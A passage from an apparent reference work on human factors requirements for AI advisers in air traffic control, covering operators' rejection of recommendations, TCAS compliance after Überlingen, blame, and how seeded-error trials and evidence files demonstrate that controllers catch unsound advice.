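Longer decisions have the same problem. Crews take 12 to 15 minutes to find a new destination by themselves, according to Kirwan, while the HAIKU diversion assistant offers up to three airports in under a minute. If a crew has 15 minutes to decide and spends five examining three proposals before rejecting them all, it has ten minutes left for a task that takes at least 12. An airline that relies on the assistant's speed when planning fuel could therefore leave crews too little time to reject the proposals and find an airport themselves.

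### What EASA requires around a refusal

Two of EASA's objectives deal directly with checking and refusing. Under HF-04, the system must be able to ask the user for a cross-check if procedures require someone to validate its decision. EASA compares this with the "two man rule" in cockpits and control rooms, where a second person checks certain actions before the first carries them out. The rule catches errors and keeps the second person aware of what is happening.

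The user must get the information early enough to intervene, given how much there is to take in and how critical the action is. The system should also ask in a suitable way, such as with a visual request when the user is busy listening. These are good design principles, but they don't set a minimum time. The comparison with a second person is also limited, because a colleague usually arrives at the check with some knowledge of the traffic, whereas a controller who sees only the adviser's summary can do little more than confirm that it makes sense.

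Under HF-05, the system proposes alternatives to the user's solution in complex situations. EASA is concerned that people under stress can fixate on one solution. A corollary requires the system to "process and act upon" a rejection, but EASA doesn't explain what acting on it means.

When the controller rejects a proposed turn, the heading adviser should at least remove that turn from the display and keep showing the conflict. It should then take the controller's new instruction into account and propose something different if the conflict remains. If it proposed the same turn ten seconds later, the controller would have to spend time rejecting it again. If it stopped showing the conflict, the controller might forget that A and B were still converging.

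HF-07 complicates the operator's right to refuse. It requires the system to detect poor decision-making by the user in a time-critical situation, then alert and assist the user. EASA suggests clues such as stress in the user's voice, and asks that the alert leave enough time to act. But when a controller rightly rejects a bad turn, the system that proposed it will classify the rejection as a poor decision. An alert would then pressure the controller to accept the turn. The system should alert only if it has new information, such as a conflict created by the controller's own solution, and not merely because the controller disagreed.

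### What should happen if the operator does nothing?

HAIKU's runway sequence assistant acts unless the controller vetoes it. At single-runway airports, it numbers the aircraft on the tower controller's display in the order they will land or take off. In one example, a British Airways aircraft approaches faster than expected, leaving too little time for a KLM aircraft to take off first. The assistant moves the landing ahead of the take-off and explains the change on request. If the controller does nothing for a short period, the assistant implements the new order.

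This saves the controller from approving every small change. But the controllers who tried it said they would probably use it when workload was high, partly to keep their skills from fading. They would then depend on a veto when they had the least time to use it. Kirwan classifies the assistant as Level 2A, where EASA expects the user to be able to check every decision. That classification is hard to defend if the veto period is shorter than a realistic check. A controller who misses the change may also keep working from the old order. If the controller still has to clear each aircraft to land or take off, that step gives them a second chance to notice.

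The better default depends on the harm done when nobody responds. Let *n* be the harm of leaving a conflict unattended, *a* the harm of carrying out an unsound turn, and *p* the chance that the recommended turn is sound. If the controller does not respond, waiting for approval costs *n*. Acting unless vetoed costs (1 − *p*)*a* on average, so it is the better default when

(1 − *p*)*a* < *n*.

Suppose that, compared with a needless rejection (*r*), an unsound turn does 20 times as much harm, as before, and an unattended conflict does five times as much. Acting on unanswered recommendations is then better if more than 75% of them are sound. Overall, 95% of the adviser's recommendations are sound, but the share is lower among unanswered ones because controllers are more likely to miss recommendations in thunderstorms, which also make the advice worse. The table is based on controllers missing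 5% of recommendations in clear weather and 40% in storms.

| | Clear weather | Thunderstorms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| No response in time | 45 | 40 | 85 |
| Unsound among these | 0.5 | 16 | 16.5 |
| Harm if the system waits for approval | 225*r* | 200*r* | 425*r* |
| Harm if the system acts unless vetoed | 10*r* | 320*r* | 330*r* |

About 19% of the unanswered recommendations are unsound, compared with 5% of all recommendations. A system that acts unless vetoed still does less harm overall, but it does more in storms. Switching defaults with the weather would reduce total harm to 210*r*, but controllers could forget which default applied. Withholding the advice in storms would reduce harm to the same level without changing what a controller's silence means.

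A requirement for either default could read:

> In a human-in-the-loop simulation of peak traffic with routine interruptions, controllers who reject a recommendation shall have a safe alternative under way before its deadline in at least 95% of cases. The system shall withdraw a recommendation once it is too late to radio it. If the system acts unless a controller vetoes the action, controllers shall veto at least 95% of unsound actions in time. After a rejection, the system shall keep displaying the conflict and shall not repeat the recommendation unless the traffic has changed.

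Some dangers arise too late for any system to meet such a requirement. Late advice may still be better than none, but the operator then has to treat it more or less as a command.

### Collision avoidance commands

Airliners carry a system called TCAS II that gives such commands as a last resort when another aircraft comes too close. It works independently of air traffic control. A traffic advisory first warns the crew, nominally 20 to 48 seconds before the aircraft are closest. The command, called a resolution advisory, follows 15 to 35 seconds before that point, according to the *ACAS II Bulletin* (2016). It directs the pilots to climb, descend or otherwise control their vertical speed.

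The international standard gives pilots five seconds to begin responding. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) calculate in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* that an aircraft in level flight then needs 3.1 seconds to reach a climb or descent rate of 1,500 feet a minute. The shortest nominal warning is 15 seconds, which leaves 6.9 seconds at the full rate, and the aircraft moves about 210 feet vertically in total. If the pilot spent another five seconds checking the command, it would move only about 85 feet.

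A pilot could also do little to check the command, because it may depend on what the other aircraft is doing. When both aircraft have TCAS II in its normal mode, the two systems coordinate so one crew climbs while the other descends. *ATC Avoiding Instructions Opposite to TCAS RA* explains that a pilot who climbs on a controller's instruction after TCAS has commanded a descent completely defeats this logic.

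### Überlingen and the rules that followed

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 passenger jet and a DHL Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were converging at the same altitude near Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller noticed late and told the Tupolev to descend. Just as its crew began descending, TCAS commanded them to climb. Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* reports that three seconds later the copilot pointed out the climb command. The captain replied that the controller was guiding them down, and the copilot asked, "descend?"

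They kept descending. The DHL crew also descended, as their own TCAS had commanded, and the aircraft collided 36 seconds after the commands began. All 71 people on board died. The controller could not see either TCAS command and did not know that the instruction contradicted one of them.

The Tupolev crew had two conflicting sources of advice, no means of telling which was right, and rules that did not settle the matter. German investigators found that the international and national rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. EUROCONTROL's *Safety Flash* (2002), issued the same month as the Überlingen collision, describes a similar case. A controller busy with another traffic conflict told a Boeing 737 to descend when it was almost head-on with an ATR 72, and seconds later TCAS commanded the ATR to descend as well.

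The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) made the priority explicit in 2003, and the European rule now has the same effect. UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, the British copy of that rule, requires pilots to follow the command immediately, even if it contradicts a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports a command, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over.

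Authority therefore switches when the command sounds. Until then, pilots must follow the controller. *ACAS Bulletin 22* repeats this rule in response to crews who manoeuvred after only a traffic advisory.

Confusion continued after the new rules. Learmount reports a later case in which a Boeing 767 crew ignored a command to descend and climbed on a controller's instruction, while the crew of an Airbus A319 correctly followed their own command to climb. The aircraft missed each other by 400 feet vertically and half a kilometre horizontally. The command "adjust vertical speed" always meant climbing or descending more slowly, but pilots also misread it and sometimes did the opposite. A later version of TCAS II replaced that command with "level off" and is better at reversing its commands when one aircraft does not comply.

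### How often do pilots comply?

Michalski and Drozdowski examined 12 months of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours. They used two methods to assess 1,176 commands that lasted at least eight seconds. Method A compares the aircraft's vertical speed with the required speed. Method B also allows for the pilot's reaction time and the time the aircraft needs to change course. The figures below are from the summary *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*.

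| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correctly, after 8 seconds | 38% | 55% |
| Followed correctly, after 12 seconds | 55% | 54% |
| Moving the opposite way, after 8 seconds | 34% | 1% |
| Moving the opposite way, after 12 seconds | 17% | 1% |

The 34% figure is mostly a result of the method used. Suppose an aircraft is descending at 2,000 feet a minute when TCAS commands a climb. A pilot who reacts in exactly five seconds and pulls up as the standard specifies will still be descending at about 550 feet a minute three seconds after starting to pull up. Method A would count this as a response in the opposite direction, while Method B would count it as correct. The airline association IATA recommends Method B to airlines that monitor their own crews, and it seems fairer.

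Even so, according to Method B, pilots failed to fly about 45% of the commands correctly. Many of these failures were responses that were too weak or too strong, so the figure is not the share of commands that pilots refused. Michalski and Drozdowski did not investigate the reasons for the failures. The radar data, updated every four seconds, also cannot show exactly when a command began.

Pilots seem unaware of much of this. The *TCAS RA Survey* drew 3,800 responses from 90 countries. About 36% of respondents had received a command in the previous five years, and about 15% of those reported an event in which the crew had not followed one as commanded. The survey was voluntary, and pilots may not have known that a response was too weak.

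Needless commands probably play a part. FlightGlobal reports that 64% of the commands in the first edition of the radar study were to level off. These commands typically occur when an aircraft climbs quickly towards its assigned altitude with another aircraft just above, and the crew may know that they were about to level off anyway. Some pilots may also rely on seeing the other aircraft, although IFALPA, the international pilots' association, warns that the aircraft they see may not be the one that triggered the command.

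Telling pilots to comply is therefore not enough. Pritchett and Fleming (2013), in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, found that pilots complied fully in 68% of runs. A training programme improved compliance, while changes to the traffic display had no significant effect. Automatic execution increased full compliance overall but greatly reduced compliance with commands to climb through the other aircraft's altitude. Airbus offers one function that reduces the number of commands in crowded airspace and another that helps crews fly them with the autopilot or its guidance display. When the autopilot executes a command automatically, the pilot can veto it instead of having to approve it, which makes sense when there is so little time for approval.

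The traffic advisory could also prepare crews better. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, wants the spoken alert to include the other aircraft's direction, distance and relative altitude, and whether it is climbing or descending.

### When should operators have to comply?

Requiring operators to almost always follow an automated command is justified only when waiting is more dangerous than occasionally following an unsound one. Collision avoidance meets the conditions below, but the heading adviser does not.

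| Condition | Collision avoidance | Heading adviser |
|---|---|---|
| There is too little time for a useful check | 15 to 35 seconds until the aircraft are closest | Often a minute or more |
| Doing nothing may be as bad as following unsound advice | Either could end in a collision | The controller usually has another solution |
| Others may depend on compliance | The other crew may have a matching command | Other aircraft wait for the controller's instructions |
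| The command is simple and the system thoroughly tested | A change in vertical speed | Many possible turns, with worse advice in storms |
| Everyone knows when the duty begins and ends | From the command until "clear of conflict" | No such moment |

The third condition is not clear-cut. In 84% of the encounters that Michalski and Drozdowski studied, only one aircraft received a command, but a pilot has no time to find out whether the other crew has one too. If each pilot independently overruled one command in ten, at least one would refuse in about 19% of encounters where both received commands.

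A duty to comply should still have a narrow exception for commands that would endanger the aircraft. For example, an aircraft near its maximum altitude may be unable to fully obey a command to climb. FlightGlobal reported that EUROCONTROL's advice after Überlingen was to "climb at least a little" and not to descend.

Removing most of the operator's freedom to refuse also shifts checking to the developer and the regulator, who must do it before the system enters service. A provider that wants to require controllers to follow its heading adviser should have to supply comparable evidence. It cannot make compliance compulsory merely because controllers reject too much advice.

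### Who takes the blame?

Operators can be blamed for accepting a recommendation or for rejecting it. An investigator may ask why a controller accepted an unsound recommended turn without checking it, or why the controller rejected a sound one for an alternative that went wrong. Rejection may feel riskier because it departs from the equipment's advice, so a controller who fears blame may accept doubtful advice.

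Software cannot be held responsible, as Kirwan agrees, but that does not settle which people should be. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the tendency to blame the nearest human operator for failures that person had little control over.

Rules can settle responsibility in advance, as they do for collision avoidance. When a pilot departs from a clearance to follow a collision avoidance command, the controller is no longer responsible for separating that aircraft from others affected by the manoeuvre. This works because the command marks a clear change of authority. A rule that freed controllers from blame whenever they followed an ordinary recommendation would encourage them to accept every one.

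Under the principle of "just culture", which European law on reporting aviation incidents supports, employers should not punish staff for decisions in keeping with their training and experience. Gross negligence and deliberate violations remain punishable. The principle protects a controller who makes an honest mistake in accepting or rejecting a recommendation, but it does not override national criminal law. A manager can also discourage rejections without formal punishment, for example by questioning every rejection and no acceptances. Supervisors should therefore review acceptances and rejections in the same way.

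Investigators can also judge the decision by what the operator could have known. EASA defines poor decision-making under HF-07 in this way, based on the information available and the goals the user had to balance. The test should also include the time available. Applying it requires a record of what the display showed and for how long. Even with a good record, people who know that an accident followed may think the warning signs were more obvious than they were.

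The fairest division makes each party responsible for what it controls. The provider should answer for whether the controller had enough time, information and alternatives, and the controller for using them with reasonable care. After the Überlingen collision, a Swiss court convicted four managers at the company that ran the control centre, where a controller had been handling two workstations alone that night. But the provider should not bear all the responsibility, because operators who feel relieved of it may follow more bad advice, as Skitka's experiment with students suggests.

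## How is it shown that the requirements are met?

A developer can show by inspection that a display contains the right information. To show that operators reject unsound recommendations, evaluators have to give them some and count how many they reject. Most published evaluations instead collect opinions, workload ratings or completed checklists, which help to improve a design but cannot show how often operators would accept an unsound recommendation.

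### From a hazard to an evidence file

Suppose a control centre expects its heading adviser to issue 100,000 recommendations a year. The hazard analysis, which lists what could go wrong and how badly, estimates that one turn in 1,000 will send an aircraft towards another that the software has overlooked. That makes 100 dangerous recommendations a year. The centre has other protections, such as an alarm for aircraft on a collision course, so its safety assessment can accept ten of these turns reaching a pilot. Controllers have to reject the other 90, which gives the requirement its figure:

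> In peak traffic, the display, procedures and training shall enable controllers to reject at least 90% of recommended turns that conflict with an aircraft the system has overlooked, early enough to have a safe alternative under way.

If the centre could tolerate only one such turn a year, controllers would have to reject 99% of them. The developer could instead improve the software until it made ten of these mistakes a year rather than 100. Controllers would then still have to reject only 90%, which takes far less testing to prove.

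In a design review, specialists compare drawings and descriptions with the requirement. They might note that the display highlights the aircraft the adviser took into account and conclude that a controller can spot any that it left out.

A prototype may show that the requirements are wrong. Suppose six controllers try an early version and four of them accept a recommended turn towards aircraft C, which is not highlighted. They say they thought the missing highlight meant C was not in the way. On this display, an aircraft that the adviser has checked and ruled out looks the same as one it has not checked. The developer could add a dashed ring around any aircraft without a usable track. But the ring will not appear if the adviser has a good track for C and predicts its climb wrongly, so the next trial needs to include both unsound turns caused by missing tracks and unsound turns caused by wrong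 predictions.

Evaluators run a human-in-the-loop simulation with the display intended for service. They count how many unsound recommended turns the controllers reject in time and how many sound ones they accept.

The evidence file then links the hazard, the requirement, the review, the prototype's failure, the dashed ring and the simulation results. It should also list any unresolved issues and identify the software version, because an update could change the mistakes the adviser makes.

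### How SESAR organises the evidence

The European programme SESAR has a standard four-step process for building such a file, which Biede and Pelchen-Medwed (2017) describe in *Effectiveness of the application of the Human Performance Assessment Process*. Specialists first learn how the new concept is meant to work, then identify its effects on people, run studies to improve and validate the concept, and finally collect the findings in a report.

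The process treats each requirement as part of an argument that needs proof. The argument has four broad claims, about people's roles, their equipment, their teamwork and the transition to the new system, and each is divided into narrower claims. The requirement above would come under the claim that people can do their tasks in normal, abnormal and degraded conditions. For each narrow claim, the guidance suggests activities, such as a task analysis or a simulation, and the specialists define what evidence would be enough to support it.

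Researchers keep a running log of problems and write a plan and a final report. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *SESAR Solution 10.02a SPR/INTEROP-OSED for V3*, a report on improved tools for separating aircraft, contains the plan, results, newly found issues, recommendations and requirements. According to SESAR's *Final Project Report*, the evidence should become more detailed as a concept matures from V1, when researchers ask whether it is feasible, to V3, the last stage before industry develops it.

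Practice fell well short of this in the programme's first phase, which ended in 2016. Biede and Pelchen-Medwed looked at 32 areas of work. Of the 21 that needed a human performance assessment, 13 used the process. The other eight did not, for reasons that included a shortage of staff and the difficulty of bringing an outsider into a project already under way.

The assessments that did take place left many issues and recommendations open. At V3, where most issues should have been closed, projects had closed an average of 30% of their issues and 24% of their recommendations, and none had closed more than 64% of its issues. The average for issues comes from only nine assessments and the average for recommendations from only four, and an open issue may be trivial. Biede and Pelchen-Medwed think a project could still proceed if the organisation that installs the system does its own assessment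 and resolves the issues that matter at its site. The risk is that the project and the organisation each assume the other has done this work.

The number of issues is not a good measure of safety either. It ranged from 4 to 278 per assessment, partly because some specialists investigated in more depth than others. A project with four issues may have a simple concept, or its assessment may have been superficial.

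### What AMC 25.1302 accepts as proof

For cockpits, the acceptable means of compliance with CS 25.1302 starts with a plan. Under the full text, which appears in EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, the manufacturer lists the requirements that apply and matches each one to a method of proof. The proof should be more rigorous for equipment that is more novel, complex and interconnected. Early agreement with EASA matters because the manufacturer gets formal credit only for work that EASA has accepted as part of the demonstration.

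The table applies the five methods to the diversion assistant.

| Method | Example | What it can prove | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of similarity | The message layout matches that of an approved system | A familiar feature has already passed | Two approved features may clash in one cockpit |
| Design description | Drawings show runway length beside each airport | The information is there | Seldom enough on its own |
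| Analysis | A calculation shows that both pilots can see the display | A physical or logical property holds | The method itself may need validation |
| Evaluation | Crews try a prototype in a simulator | Crews run into particular problems | The prototype may differ from the final product, and EASA is usually absent |
| Test | Crews use the final version with EASA present | The product works in the conditions tested | It covers few of the situations that will arise in service |

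The American guidance, FAA's *AC 25.1302-1* (2013), aims to harmonise with the European text. The difference between an evaluation and a test matters. For cockpit alerts, guidance collected by the US Department of Transportation (2013) states that a manufacturer's own evaluations can contribute to a finding of compliance but are not sufficient for one.

None of these methods has a set pass mark. EASA considers it infeasible to set criteria for how often crews may err in an evaluation. In most cases, it also considers it infeasible to predict the probability of crew error well enough to support compliance. It warns that a trial may produce no errors only because the scenarios were too simple, and that errors may come from bad design, unrealistically hard scenarios or too little training.

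This is a serious objection to a requirement with a 90% threshold. It is strongest for the open-ended errors that EASA had in mind, such as turning the wrong knob, because nobody can list every opportunity to make them. Opportunities for error are easier to count when operators accept or reject recommendations, because each recommendation is one opportunity. Controllers who reject 90% of unsound turns in a simulation have passed a defined test, but the objection still means that their result is not a forecast that exactly ten dangerous turns a year will reach a pilot.

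The choice of participants also affects the result. A test pilot, whose job is to look for faults, may reject a bad recommendation to divert that a tired airline crew would accept. *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario Based Human Factors Evaluation*, a white paper from the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA), points out that industry guidance lacks detailed criteria for choosing representative pilots.

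The methods for showing that machine learning systems meet the requirements are not yet settled. In Issue 2 of its concept paper, EASA planned to complete its anticipated means of compliance using research, certification projects and industry standards. It proposed draft means of compliance in 2025, but these are not yet in force.

### Measures and their weaknesses

Evaluators have many ways to find out what operators notice, feel and do. Only the last row of the table lists a direct measure of whether operators accept correct recommendations and reject incorrect ones.

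| Measure | How it works | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness probes (SAGAT) | Freeze the simulation, blank the screens and ask about the traffic | Whether the controller knows where C is | The freeze interrupts the work, and the questions give hints |
| Workload ratings (NASA-TLX) | Rate six aspects of the task afterwards | Whether the work felt demanding | Brief peaks disappear, and low workload may mean less checking |
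| Trust scales | Agree or disagree with statements about the system | Whether attitudes changed | Weakly linked to behaviour |
| Eye tracking | Record where the controller looks | Whether the controller looked at C | Looking is not the same as noticing |
| Brain signals | Record electrical activity through the scalp | Changes in mental effort during the task | The cause of a change is uncertain |
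| Response times | Time each step from display to radio call | Whether refusal fits the time available | A fast answer may come from skill or from not checking |
| Correct acceptance and rejection rates | Compare decisions with an agreed answer | Whether operators tell good advice from bad | Needs many unsound cases and a reliable answer key |

The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) suits the problem of the overlooked aircraft well. The evaluators could stop the simulation just after a recommendation appears and ask which aircraft is nearest to the proposed track. A controller who doesn't name C is unlikely to have rejected the turn for the right reason. But the question draws attention to C, so the evaluators can't restart the simulation and count a later rejection as a success. They need separate runs for the questions and the decisions.

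NASA-TLX measures workload through ratings of mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. A controller who is overloaded for one minute of an otherwise quiet 20-minute session may rate the whole session as moderate, even though that minute is when they would be most likely to accept a bad turn. A lower workload rating may mean that the adviser made the traffic easier to check, or that the controller stopped checking it.

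Eye tracking can help explain why a controller wrongly accepted a recommendation. In Skitka's terms, it can suggest whether the controller missed the evidence, by never looking at C, or saw it and discounted it. Questionnaires are poor at distinguishing the two, as the pilots' false memories in the fire warning trials suggest.

Brain signals are harder to interpret. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025) report that adding a heat map to a display significantly reduced workload, as measured by brain activity, and made participants more willing to use the system. This is very probably the ARTIMATION experiment described earlier, which also had 11 experts and 10 students. Yet all 11 of ARTIMATION's experts preferred the display without the heat map.

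Which display is better therefore depends on whether one looks at brain activity, willingness to use the system or stated preference. None of these shows how well the participants judged the solutions, so the pass mark should still depend on their decisions.

### Trials with deliberately unsound recommendations

In a seeded-error trial, the evaluators mix unsound recommendations with sound ones. Participants know, as they would in service, that the system can be wrong, but not when or how often. The unsound recommendations should be mistakes the system could make, preferably taken from its own failures in development, because catching an obvious error, such as a 170-degree turn, would prove little.

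Controllers also reject sound turns that differ from their own plan, so a rejection doesn't prove that the controller saw the fault. Matched pairs of scenarios help separate these two reasons. Some controllers get the recommended turn with aircraft C in the way, and others get the same turn in the same traffic but with C safely elsewhere. If 90% reject the turn in the first case and 10% in the second, most of the rejections in the first case were because of C. If 90% reject it in both cases, they dislike the turn regardless of where C is.

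The evaluators also need to check that the trial is hard enough. They can have a comparison group use a display without the highlights or the dashed ring. If this group also catches everything, the trial was probably too easy to test the display.

#### How many trials are enough?

Suppose controllers catch only 90% of unsound recommendations. The chance that they catch *n* in a row is 0.9ⁿ, which is 5.2% for 28 trials and 4.7% for 29. A run of 29 without a miss therefore has less than a 5% chance of happening if the true rate is 90% or less, so it shows with 95% confidence that the rate is higher. Showing a rate above 99% takes 299 trials without a miss, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%.

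A test that allows no misses can fail a good system through bad luck. Allowing one or two misses makes the test fairer but longer.

| Unsound recommendations | Misses allowed | Chance of passing if controllers catch 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 4.7% | 23% | 75% |
| 46 | 1 | 4.8% | 32% | 92% |
| 61 | 2 | 4.9% | 41% | 98% |

Even controllers who catch 99% would fail the 29-trial test a quarter of the time. The 46-trial version seems better. Controllers who catch 95% are likely to fail any test of this size, so a developer who expects a result near the threshold should plan for many more trials.

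The sample requirement at the start of this reference set a 90% threshold for catching unsound recommendations, tested with 50 of them. Controllers who caught 45 would meet the requirement as worded, but this result would show with 95% confidence only that their true detection rate is above about 80%. To show with the same confidence that the true rate is above 90%, they could miss no more than one.

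#### Why not wait for real mistakes?

Evaluators could wait for the system to make enough errors of its own instead of using artificial ones. If 5% of its recommendations are unsound, collecting 29 unsound cases would take about 580 recommendations, or 29 shifts at 20 recommendations a shift. If 0.1% are unsound, as in the hazard analysis above, it would take about 29,000 recommendations, or 1,450 shifts. Collecting the 299 cases needed to show 99% would take about 5,980 recommendations at the 5% rate and 299,000 at the 0.1% rate. The centre would need three years of traffic, during which real aircraft would depend on controllers whose performance nobody had yet demonstrated.

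Seeding errors solves this problem, but it can make errors more common in the test than in real use. Fifty unsound turns in 1,000 match the natural error rate of an adviser that is right 95% of the time, but are 50 times too many for one that is right 99.9% of the time. A controller who catches a bad turn every shift has much more reason to keep looking than one who has seen none for months.

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search for tools in cluttered images. The participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. The task was far simpler than air traffic control, so the figures won't be the same there, but controllers will probably also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. A trial with many seeded errors is therefore likely to overestimate the share that operators would catch in normal work.

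One remedy is to give each controller 40 sound recommendations and a single unsound one near the end. 46 controllers would then handle 1,886 recommendations, which would take each person about two shifts. The rate of unsound advice would still be 2.4%, about 24 times the natural rate of the better system. The evaluators could also run the trial at two rates of unsound advice. If controllers catch a smaller share of errors at the lower rate, they will probably catch a smaller share still in service. The evidence file should state the rate beside the result, because a figure such as "94% caught" is hard to interpret without it.

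#### Why repeated trials with one person are not independent

The calculation of 29 trials assumes that the results are independent. Suppose that nine controllers in ten catch every unsound turn and the tenth catches none, so the average detection rate is 90%. If 29 different controllers, chosen at random, see one unsound turn each, the chance of a perfect score is 4.7%, as the calculation predicts. If one controller sees all 29, the chance is 90%, because it depends only on which controller was chosen.

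Real differences between people are smaller, but they still reduce what repeated trials are worth. A common approximation divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of trials per person and ρ is how strongly one person's results resemble each other, from 0 for not at all to 1 for completely. With a ρ of 0.2, 50 trials are worth:

| Arrangement | Equivalent independent trials |
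|---|---|
| 50 controllers, 1 trial each | 50 |
| 10 controllers, 5 trials each | 28 |
| 5 controllers, 10 trials each | 18 |
| 1 controller, 50 trials | 5 |

Ten controllers with five trials each fall just short of 29. The formula also doesn't account for learning. A controller who has caught one turn towards an overlooked aircraft will look for the next. The first unsound turn each controller sees is therefore the most informative, and evaluators should report it separately.

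Similar cases cause the same problem as repeated participants. Results from 29 recommended turns that were all calculated without an aircraft that had no usable track provide little evidence about turns based on a wrongly predicted climb. A small control centre may not have 46 controllers qualified for the traffic in question. It could pool results with other centres that use the same system and procedures, or accept a weaker claim and say so.

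### HAIKU: 27 issues and a better design

Kirwan's 165 requirements have been tried most fully on the HAIKU prototypes. One prototype, the startle assistant, directs a lone pilot to the relevant instruments after a sudden shock. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* describes reviews in which design teams went through the requirements as questions, typically for a full day.

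The review of the startle assistant raised 27 issues for redesign or further testing. The team refined how the display shows whether the assistant is on, and considered whether the assistant's guidance might interfere with other alerts in an emergency. They also added workload measures and a systematic search for possible failures. Many questions about training and the organisation had no answer yet because nobody had designed the training or chosen an airline.

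This is good evidence that the questions help designers find problems, and the teams considered the reviews useful. It is weaker evidence that the questions help find more problems than an ordinary review would, because HAIKU had no comparison team working without the list. The 27 issues also do not show whether pilots recover better with the redesigned assistant. That would require comparing their performance before and after the changes.

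### A rail simulation with the right people and no performance data

*ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (Dressler, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) describes a European assessment of automatic train operation. Thirteen traffic controllers, six network controllers and seven train drivers took part in seven days of simulation in the Netherlands. Each team worked through a delay and a disruption with ordinary trains, then repeated both with trains that drove themselves under a driver's supervision.

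| Measure | Ordinary trains, or before | Automated trains, or after |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic controllers' workload in the delay, out of 7 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Network controllers' workload in the delay, out of 7 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| All operators' trust in automation, out of 5 | 3.5 | 3.2 |

The rise in workload during the delay was statistically significant, but the difference in workload during the disruption was not. Dressler and colleagues attribute the extra work mainly to a mismatch between the automation, the traffic management software and Dutch procedures. For example, network controllers had to replan train paths for delays that traffic controllers normally handle themselves.

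The comparison is uncertain because the sessions with automated trains always came second. Participants said those runs were easier because they already knew the scenarios. This familiarity should have lowered their workload ratings, which makes the rise more convincing. But fatigue and unfamiliar functions could have raised the ratings. Starting half the teams with the automated trains would have helped to separate these effects.

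The fall in trust may have been the right response, because the controllers had just used software that made their work harder.

The assessment has no performance results. Technical faults interrupted some runs, and the team decided not to analyse the system's logs. The traffic management software did not detect conflicts or suggest solutions, so the controllers had no such recommendations to accept or reject. The drivers were test drivers, who may not be representative of ordinary drivers, a problem GAMA raises for test pilots. Participants rated the simulation's realism at 3.5 out of 5 on average, with drivers rating it lower than traffic controllers did.

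Dressler and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and call the results intermediate. The study provides useful evidence that the procedures need work before the automation enters service, but no evidence about over-reliance on a dispatching adviser.

### AI4REALNET and tests of the software itself

AI4REALNET, a European project on AI for railways, air traffic and power grids, has a broader plan. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the project's entry in the European Commission's research database, describes 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios. Software agents simulate failures and cyberattacks to test how well the AI withstands and recovers from them. The plan also includes methods for measuring operators' workload, trust and experience. AI4REALNET's *Evaluation and test protocols* organises the work into two validation campaigns.

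The simulated failures could be particularly useful for seeded-error trials. If corrupted data makes a dispatching system propose a bad route, the evaluators have an unsound recommendation from the system itself, with any explanation it would give in service.

So far, the human results lag behind the technical ones. The report on progress to September 2025 describes the evaluation framework but gives no results from rail or air traffic operators. Among the publications that CORDIS lists for the project, only one mentions a user evaluation in its title, and it concerns congestion in a power grid. The project runs until 31 March 2027, according to the University of Kassel, so results from rail and air traffic operators may still be published.

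Another approach is to examine the AI as if it were a trainee. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) use a simulator course that the regulator has certified for trainee controllers, and expert instructors judge the AI's work. NATS, the main British air traffic service provider, led the research. The course is a more realistic test than the simplified traffic problems common in academic studies, and it could provide a trustworthy figure for how often the AI's advice is sound.

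But the humans in this test are the examiners, so it doesn't measure whether a busy controller would notice the AI's mistakes. Even an AI that passed would sometimes be wrong. A provider needs evidence about both the AI and the controllers, because the number of bad turns that reach pilots depends on how often the AI recommends them and how often controllers accept them.

### Does a completed checklist prove anything?

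A sceptic could say that all these processes mainly produce paperwork. A tick beside "Can the controller detect unsound advice?" shows that somebody asked the question, but that person may have wanted the answer to be yes. Biede and Pelchen-Medwed partly share this concern. They warn that projects may apply SESAR's process just to show conformance, and they found no system for reviewing the content of assessments against similar criteria.

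The sceptic is right that a ticked checklist item does not show that a requirement is met. A checklist is still useful because it helps stop a team from forgetting a question. Without one, HAIKU's designers might have noticed the possible clash between their assistant and other cockpit alerts anyway, or they might have noticed it only after an incident.

Evidence proves that a requirement is met only if it could have shown the opposite. The finding that 45 of 46 controllers rejected the turn towards the overlooked aircraft in time meets this standard, because the developer had to run a test to learn the result. The statement that the display highlights relevant aircraft does not, because adding the highlights is enough to make it true.

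Even a real test can become paperwork if the developer repeats it until it passes. When controllers catch just under 90% of unsound turns, a 29-trial test passes them nearly 5% of the time. Over ten attempts, the chance of at least one pass is about 38%. An evidence file that contains only the successful attempt would look impeccable. The following requirement would prevent this:

For each requirement marked as met, the evidence file shall state the method of proof, the result that would have counted as failure, and the results of every attempt. In trials that include unsound recommendations, an assessor independent of the developer shall select them and keep the selection secret from the developer and the participants until the trial is over.

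An independent assessor chooses the errors for the trial because developers know their system's weaknesses and may unintentionally choose errors that their display happens to reveal. Keeping the cases secret also prevents training aimed at the test. The assessor needs access to the developer's failure records, or the trial may include only mistakes that an outsider can imagine.

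## What happens to the requirements once a system is in service?

Controllers who pass a simulation test can fall below the same standard a year later without anyone noticing. The traffic changes, the developer updates the software, and controllers get used to accepting advice. The organisation that uses the system therefore has to keep measuring how operators use it. So far, little of that information is public for the largest recent American deployment.

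### SMART, from three airports to the whole country

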